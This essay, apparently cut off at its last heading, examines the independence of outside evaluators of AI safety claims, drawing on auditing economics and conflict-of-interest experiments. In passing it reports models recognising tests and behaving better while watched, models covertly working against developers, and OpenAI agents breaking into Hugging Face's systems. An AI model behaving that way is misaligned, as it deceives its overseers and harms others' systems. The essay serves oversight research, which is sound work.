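# The Independence of Outside Arbiters in Disputes over AI Safety Claims

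## What an arbiter of an AI safety claim does

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published a report judging that its models carried little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic gave private data to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, for a review of that judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself.

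Disputes over AI safety claims arise because the companies that build the most capable AI models know far more about them than anyone else and have a commercial stake in what the public believes. Outsiders therefore judge the companies' claims. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. But outsiders usually depend on someone with an interest in the verdict, whether the company, a donor or a government.

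A safety claim is a checkable statement about an AI system's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards, or about the practices of its developer, the company that builds it. Both companies and critics make safety claims. An arbiter is an outside person or body with the task of judging whether a contested claim is true. The verdict need not be binding. METR, for example, was an arbiter even though its review bound nobody.

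An arbiter is impartial if it reaches the verdict the evidence supports, whichever party that favours. It is independent if it has no ties that would reward or punish it for its verdict. Independence helps protect impartiality, but an arbiter can reach the right verdict without it or the wrong verdict with it. If a developer pays a laboratory only for favourable results, and the laboratory tests a model that is in fact harmless, its report will be correct, though it would have reported the same about a dangerous model. An arbiter without any ties can still be wrong because it lacked time, skill or the right documents. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got only four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent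 evaluator often needs twenty days or more.

People still ask about an arbiter's ties, because a reader who cannot rerun the tests can at least find out who paid for them. This is the reason for a further term, independence in appearance, which means the absence of ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the verdict, even if the arbiter is honest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Readers who do not share an evaluator's outlook may trust it less, even if that outlook has not affected its measurements.

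### What the parties disagree about

The simplest disputes are about what a model can do, such as whether it can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that an outsider needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat a developer's test. Small changes in wording or settings can change the result. The outsider also has to consider whether the test measures the right thing. A model that can answer questions about pathogens may still be unable to guide anyone through making a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out.

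An arbiter needs more than the finished model to judge claims about behaviour, which concern what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or works against the people who run it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk lies in the procedures around it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better while it lasts, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo was preparing at the time to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so the argument served its own plans, but the difficulty is real. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo examine whether its models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", the materials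 it offered included unreleased models, training data, behaviours it had already flagged and records of its interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

To judge whether a safeguard works, an outsider has to attack the version the developer runs, with the methods a criminal might use. The outsider also has to find out how the developer uses it, because a filter can withstand every attack and still protect nothing on systems where it has not been switched on. Apollo Research's examples of such questions are whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. To answer them, an outsider needs internal records and people to question about those records.

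To establish the cause of an incident, an arbiter needs logs from the time and access to the staff who were there. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. They rated these agents' judgment and reliability significantly below those of human researchers. The researchers therefore needed the capacity to read the logs as well as access to them.

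Developers write policies that commit them to act when their systems reach a certain level of danger, and the dispute is over whether they have reached it. To judge that, an outsider needs the exact wording of the threshold and the developer's internal figures to compare with it. For Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the question is more about the company than about any one model. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing and interviews with its researchers.

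Even when the parties have the figures, they may be comparing different things. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR found that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reported. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's baseline was the speed it would have had without AI, while METR's was the company's actual speed in 2025. Before anyone can decide whether the company has crossed a threshold, someone has to settle which comparison the threshold requires.

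Sometimes the arbiter judges whether the developer's argument supports its claim, without determining whether the claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a holistic review, in which the reviewer follows the reasoning from test results to conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR (2026) did this kind of review of Anthropic's February argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public text in line with METR's updated review. For a separate review of the risk that the same model might commit sabotage, METR (2026) used public material, its own earlier measurements and a non-public version of Anthropic's report. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so an arbiter who finds that the evidence does not support a claim has not shown that the claim is false.

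### Who does the judging

"Evaluator" is the loosest of the titles. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an auditor as someone who systematically examines an organisation's claims, records and activities to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Nobody was yet auditing frontier AI companies in December 2025 by their strict definition, which also requires deep access to non-public information.

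They also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. Present-day arbiters, then, cannot exclude the possibility that a determined developer has misled them. (Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get some of the auditing work they recommend. On this point they are confessing a weakness, which makes them easier to believe.)

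An incident investigator starts from an event and works back to its causes. An expert panel weighs evidence that others have gathered and seldom runs its own tests. Unlike the others, a regulator has the legal power to demand documents and punish a refusal. Regulators mostly lack that power over AI. No law yet requires outside evaluations of the kind in dispute here, NPR reported, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends them for large developers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, with governments setting minimum requirements for independence and competence and punishing negligent audits.

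One body may fill several of these roles, and some outsiders fill none of them. The Frontier Model Forum's list of functions includes both checking a developer's claims and "supplementation", in which the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra hands. Goodfire, one of four firms that OpenAI presented as independent assessors in November 2026, seems mainly to provide supplementation. ITPro reported that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging, and that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. This work may be very useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to arbitration.

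The bodies that come up most often are these:

- METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. By its own account METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge.
- Apollo Research specialises in whether AI systems can evade human control, for example by deceiving their users or designers.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory. At OpenAI it will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
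- SecureBio tests models for abilities in biology, and reviews what developers write about biological weapons.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on standards for audits and carries out none itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.
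- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests models, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. Tests by the two institutes have turned up safety problems that developers fixed before release, Brundage and colleagues note.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a set of accounts

Like a financial auditor, an arbiter of an AI safety claim is an outsider who inspects confidential material and publishes an opinion on it. But financial auditors follow common rules, so after an audit failure such as those at Enron and Wirecard, an investigator can usually identify the rule that somebody broke, whereas for an AI evaluation there is often no such rule.

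The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. When NIST, the American standards agency, outlined a standard for AI testing in 2025, it declined to prescribe particular methods because they were changing too fast. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have since begun to write guidance for outside evaluators, including the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare, though such guidance is far from equivalent to an accounting code.

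Evaluators acknowledge uncertainty about their own methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the exact test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each step towards systems of many interacting agents adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce could give no single answer on whether current evaluations are sufficient.

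Evaluators usually propose more time and access for evaluators as the remedy, so readers might discount some of this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has no apparent motive of that kind, and he wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

A post by Redwood Research criticises the conclusions that people draw from the tests. Anthropic judged, with moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model likely had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. The post argues that this judgement rests on claims of reliability that neither capability tests nor "auditing games" (exercises in which investigators try to find a flaw planted in a model) strongly support. It finds the same kind of claim in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study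 of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The weakness therefore affects the arbiter's verdict as much as the developer's. Testing is still useful. Stosz counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current AIs game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it.

Secrecy makes all this worse. Some information about a model would help malicious actors, and some, such as how much computing power went into training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as reasons for showing evaluators what it will not show the public. Apollo Research's solution is for an outsider to read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. That works to the extent that readers trust the outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment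 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster.

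The last difficulty is that, for now, people with no ties to the AI companies often do not understand the subject. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The work takes both technical skill and knowledge of governance, and Kahn notes that the few people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in assuring the safety of critical systems, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people under review. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also houses some AI company staff, and that some of those directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees.

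### Where an interested party can get a hold

An arbiter can depend on an interested party at six points, and it may be independent at one but not at another. The most familiar is money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has said that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. The second is selection. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts raised as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The third is access, which determines what the arbiter can find. According to Mother Jones, Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

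After the arbiter reaches a finding, the developer may still control its publication. A redaction right lets the developer remove information from the report, and a veto lets it stop the report altogether. Reuters reported that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish anything. Control over procedure is less visible. Somebody writes the terms of reference, which set what the arbiter is asked, what it may examine and to whom it reports, and somebody decides which side sees a draft and may answer it. The sixth point is dismissal, which seldom has to be explicit in this field because participation is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a verdict can let the agreement run out and invite a different arbiter next time.

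## How dependence changes a verdict, and how far to discount it

An arbiter that wrongly clears a developer has either missed a fault or found one and not reported it. A standard definition of audit quality in accounting makes the same distinction. According to *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality in *Auditor size and audit quality* as the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach".

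An arbiter's quality is *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance that it finds a fault that exists and *r* is the chance that it reports a fault it has found. An arbiter that finds 80% of faults and reports half of them scores 0.4, the same as one that finds 40% and reports them all. A reader who sees only the published verdicts cannot tell the two apart. Short deadlines and restricted access lower *d*. The threat of dismissal lowers *r*, and a veto keeps faults from the public even if the arbiter is honest.

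### When silence pays

An arbiter that has found a fault, and thinks only of its own interests, will compare two expected losses. If it reports the fault, it may lose the client. If it keeps quiet, somebody may find out. Let *p* be the chance that an adverse report costs it the client, *V* the value of that client's future business, *e* the chance of exposure, and *L* the loss that exposure would bring. Silence pays when

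*p* × *V* > *e* × *L*

Suppose an arbiter who issues an adverse report has a 50% chance of losing a developer whose future business is worth $2 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $1 million. If the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure would cost the arbiter $8 million, silence has an expected cost of $0.8 million, so the arbiter keeps quiet. At a 15% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence rises to $1.2 million, and the arbiter would do better to report.

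DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm should resist its clients better than a small one, and the inequality shows why. If exposure would cost an arbiter all of its *n* clients, each worth *V*, then *L* is *n* × *V* and the condition becomes *p* > *e* × *n*. With the first set of odds, an arbiter with four clients earns more by staying silent, while one with six earns more by being honest. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, accordingly treats the spreading of fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good audits. An AI arbiter that depends on fees from developers cannot spread its income widely, because so few companies build the most capable models.

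The field evidence is mixed, though *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that auditors were stricter with larger clients, to protect their reputations. That would make sense if *L*, like *V*, rises with the size of the client. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm could easily do without it. *V* can also be something other than money. An arbiter that charges no fees, such as METR, would still lose access if developers stopped inviting it in.

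### How far a verdict should move the reader

An example with invented figures shows how much less a reader learns from a clean verdict when an arbiter suppresses faults. Suppose 70 of 100 safety claims are true, so a reader who knows nothing else should be 70% confident in any one of them. An honest arbiter that raises no false alarms clears all 70 true claims. It finds the fault in 24 of the 30 false ones (80%) and misses six. Of its 76 clean verdicts, 70 are right, so a clean verdict raises the reader's confidence from 70% to about 92%. The table repeats the calculation for arbiters that behave differently.

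| Arbiter and verdict | True claims that get this verdict | False claims that get it | How often the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest arbiter, clean verdict | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Arbiter that suppresses half the faults it finds, clean verdict | 70 | 18 | 80% |
| Three honest arbiters, company publishes any clean verdict | 70 | about 15 | 83% |
| Arbiter inclined to alarm, adverse verdict | 21 | 24 | 53% |
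| Arbiter inclined to alarm, clean verdict | 49 | 6 | 89% |

A clean verdict from an arbiter that suppresses half its findings is still evidence, but it moves the reader less than half as far as one from an honest arbiter. Readers seldom know which kind of arbiter they have. If they think the two kinds equally likely, a clean verdict should leave them about 85% confident. An honest arbiter with a visible tie therefore loses about a third of its persuasive power, which is the practical reason for arbiters to appear independent as well as be independent.

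Opinion shopping, which means seeking the arbiter most likely to give a favourable verdict, does damage even when every arbiter is honest. Suppose a company quietly tries three arbiters who each catch a false claim 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. All three will catch a false claim only 51% of the time, and the other 49% of the time the company has a clean verdict to publish. With ten arbiters, a published clean verdict would raise the reader's confidence only to 72%, barely above where it started. The harm comes entirely from the secrecy, because if the company had published all three verdicts and all were clean, the reader could be more than 99% confident.

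These sums change if the arbiters' errors are not independent. Three arbiters that run the same tests may all miss the same six false claims. The company then gains nothing by trying a second or third arbiter, and three clean verdicts are no stronger evidence than one.

An arbiter inclined to alarm makes the opposite error. In the example, it finds the same 24 real faults as the honest arbiter but also wrongly faults 30% of the true claims, raising 21 false alarms. Its adverse verdict is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. How far to discount that verdict depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If only half the claims had been true, the same arbiter's adverse verdicts would have been right 73% of the time.

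### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

The arbiter in the example suppresses findings but never invents them, so when it publishes a fault, the reader can be certain that the claim is false. Its rare adverse verdicts are therefore much stronger evidence than its frequent clean ones. For the arbiter inclined toward alarm, clean verdicts deserve more trust than adverse ones.

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, turned this into a theory of political advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied it to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

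The value of such advice depends on what it takes to change the leader's mind. Suppose an official will allow a model's release unless there is at least a 60% chance that the developer's safety claim is false. The alarm-inclined arbiter can never change this official's decision, because its adverse verdict raises that chance only to 53%. The lenient arbiter changes the decision in 12 cases out of 100, correctly each time. If these were the only arbiters available, an official inclined to trust the company would do better to consult the lenient one. Calvert's model also shows that a rational person may choose advisers who share their leaning, even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value in itself. An official who wants to be 85% sure that the claim is true before allowing release would do better with the alarm-inclined arbiter. Its clean verdict is enough to meet that threshold, while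 a clean verdict from the lenient arbiter raises the chance that the claim is true only to 80%.

To use Calvert's result, a reader has to know which way the arbiter leans. A reader who expects METR to lean towards alarm might have given extra weight to its verdict that Anthropic's models had carried little risk, while a reader who thinks METR depends too much on developers' goodwill might have discounted the same verdict. A shrewd arbiter could also publish a minor criticism to make its general approval more credible.

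### Bias without a decision to mislead

The inequality above describes an arbiter that knows it has found a fault and decides whether to say so. Moore and colleagues (2006) think this is the rarer case. In what they call moral seduction, professionals gradually come to slant their conclusions without noticing, because they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence and believe the result.

The 2006 article suggests that a bad audit can grow out of small concessions. In the first year, an auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. Objecting to something slightly worse the next year would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, and the article contains no new experiment. But an arbiter that reviews one model after another from the same developer,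 each time with a safety argument adapted from the last, would face the same temptation.

Three of the same scholars, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, later gave 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases for which accounting rules had no clear answer (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010). They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. This statistically significant difference appeared even though the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Since the cases had no correct answers, nobody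 can say whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict.

The other two experiments each used 112 members of the public. In groups of four, they played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and valued a fictional company. After reporting to their principals, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. The bonus gave the agents a reason to drop their partisan views, but they failed to do so. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

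In one experiment, agents received a fixed fee, a share of their principal's gains, or the hope of future business. The arrangement changed how often they endorsed their principal's figure in public, but it made no significant difference to their private valuations. The other experiment paid all agents a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their principals. The partisan gap appeared again, and closer acquaintance did not significantly widen it. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and condition, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship, so they are better evidence that taking a side distorts judgment than that money is harmless.

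Arbiters of AI safety claims do not normally start out as advocates, but some evaluators also help a developer improve its safeguards, and others campaign for regulation. Either might find it hard to put that role aside when judging. In the auditor experiment, half the auditors worked out the right accounting before they saw the company's version, and the order made no detectable difference. The experiment therefore does not support having arbiters form their own view before reading the developer's, though that remedy is plausible because people accept someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they make one themselves.

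Mark Nelson, an accounting scholar, questioned the policy conclusion and wanted more data before anyone reformed the auditing system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system it profited from. They may be right, but their reply does not provide the data Nelson wanted.

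### What disclosure can repair

When an arbiter has a tie to a client, the usual response is to disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe disclosure as the one constant across conflict-of-interest policies. AI evaluators such as METR have adopted the practice too.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Some of the 147 students in the experiment were estimators, who guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more when their estimators guessed accurately, and others earned more when their estimators guessed high. The experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest to only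 some of the estimators.

The average jar held $18.16. Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers with an interest in high guesses suggested $20.16 when that interest was hidden and $24.16 when the experimenters disclosed it. Estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for estimators who received conflicted advice without a warning.

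Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. They may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The coin experiment had a flaw. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate less accurate. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment meant to fix this, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand, and each kept the same partner for four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly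 more after a warning, but they still earned over a third less, $0.87 per house instead of $1.37. Their average estimates also rose, though not by a statistically significant amount.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three studies in which other researchers found conditions under which disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and recipients received feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first.

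Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to recognise. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly a lie. Church and Kuang's set-up punished bad advisers automatically once a recipient chose to impose sanctions. In real life, a biased adviser can usually claim an honest difference of opinion. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is useful for AI. When an arbiter reports a test result others can repeat, a false report is risky, so the more hopeful experiments may be a fair guide. But an arbiter has the deniability Cain and Banker describe when it gives an opinion on a developer's argument from evidence the public cannot see.

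Reputation may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which agents had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients. The clients in their experiment were the people who relied on the advice, but AI arbiters that compete for work mostly compete for developers' business, so competition may well bias them in developers' favor.

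A reader who responds perfectly to a disclosure still cannot recover what the arbiter left out. In the worked example, a reader who learns of the tie may correctly lower their confidence in a clean verdict from 92% to 80%, but cannot tell which 12 of the 100 claims are false claims whose faults the arbiter found and hid. Readers also cannot tell from the disclosure how strongly the tie affects the arbiter. A clean verdict from an arbiter that suppressed a tenth of its findings would deserve 89% confidence, but that arbiter's conflict-of-interest statement could be word for word the same.

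Disclosing the evidence achieves much more than disclosing a payment. A company that publishes every verdict it commissioned completely undoes the harm of opinion shopping, whereas a statement that it paid the arbiter it quotes does not reveal the others. Cain and colleagues (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. Cain also allows that disclosure should help experienced readers who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors or managers in government agencies. A government institute reading an evaluator's report might be in that position, but most of the public is not.

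### Pressure, selection and shared outlook

A funder puts pressure on an arbiter when the arbiter expects to lose something by an unwelcome verdict. For a company-funded arbiter that may be the next contract. For one that depends on donors worried about AI, it may be the next grant, and the temptation is then to find danger. Such an arbiter also runs less risk of exposure if its claim is about catastrophe, because a year without a catastrophe does not refute a warning. (A false report of what a model can do is easier to catch, since someone else can run the test.)

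A funder can get a slanted verdict without pressuring anyone, by choosing an arbiter who already agrees with it. A developer may choose evaluators who set a high bar for calling a model dangerous, and a donor may fund people who set a low one. Both arbiters would report what they believe, so guaranteeing their income would not remove the slant. Arbiters also select themselves, since people who think AI could be catastrophic are presumably more eager than others to spend their careers testing it for danger.

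A shared outlook can affect arbiters no matter who chose them. Evaluators who learned the same methods, work in the same buildings and worry about the same scenarios may overlook the same faults and raise the same false alarms. Critics make this complaint about evaluators close to effective altruism, but it applies equally to engineers who used to work for the developers and take the industry's habits for granted.

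These causes should produce different patterns of verdicts. If an arbiter's verdicts change when its funder changes, pressure is the likely cause. If each arbiter stays consistent but different funders end up with different arbiters, selection is more likely. If arbiters with opposed funders agree and later turn out to be wrong together, a shared outlook is probably the cause. The experiments on auditors and coin jars cannot show which cause matters most among AI evaluators, because none of them tested AI evaluators.

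One practical response is to consult arbiters with opposite leanings. Suppose the arbiter that suppresses half its findings and the one inclined to alarm both examine the 100 claims, and their errors are independent. When both clear a claim, the reader can be about 93% confident in it, slightly more than after a clean verdict from a single honest arbiter. If a shared outlook makes them miss the same faults, confidence falls to 89%, no higher than after a clean verdict from the alarm-inclined arbiter alone.

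The sum assumes that each arbiter reports as it would have without the other. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail. In its model, a leader can consult an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less, one who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to exclude the like-minded adviser to keep the other truthful.

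## Who pays the arbiter

In the laboratory, Moore and colleagues could not show that the way an agent was paid changed what the agent privately believed. The evidence from working auditors is stronger. The best of it comes from a two-year experiment with factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

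### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for reporting false readings, and a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

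Many of the audits appeared to be partly fictitious because plants paid too little for them. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them. The industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was not acting on them.

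The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and chose the other 233 by lot for a new arrangement, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
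- Engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

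Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against a second measurement. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.

| Measure | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
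| Share just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports that a pollutant was within its limit, as a share of all readings | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backchecks showed levels above it. Auditors had reason to report false figures just under the limit, because these cleared the plant without looking suspiciously good. The new arrangement eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

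Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within its limit at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme. (On the smaller set of readings that the researchers could pair with backchecks, the gain in accuracy within firms pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.)

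About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new arrangement were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. Part of the difference also came from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

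The plants had a reason to respond because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the trial, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In most places, there is no such regulator to act on an honest verdict about an AI model, so the verdict has to take effect through publicity, customers or the developer's own decision to act.

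### Why nobody can say which change did the work

Every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes together, because the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately and doubted that some would do much alone. A flat fee from a pool does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody checks a fifth of the readings. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the sampling. In the inequality for when an auditor gains by staying silent, assignment and the pool reduced what the auditor could lose by reporting a fault, while backchecks raised the chance of exposure.

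A few results hint at which parts of the new rules mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This compares two years rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may also have changed. Auditors at plants under the old rules also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise visit to one of their clients, which suggests that checking itself has an effect. Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation, because auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more.

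The trial is therefore limited evidence about payment. Auditors told the truth much more often when the plant neither chose nor paid them and somebody checked their work, but the trial does not show that changing the payer alone would have been enough. It also did not test a fund that depends on contributions from the industry, because the money in the pool had been raised for the study.

The auditors in Gujarat also took measurements that a second team could repeat within days, using the same equipment and procedures. The result therefore applies better to repeatable tests of AI models than to opinions on a developer's argument.

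### Bond ratings and drug trials

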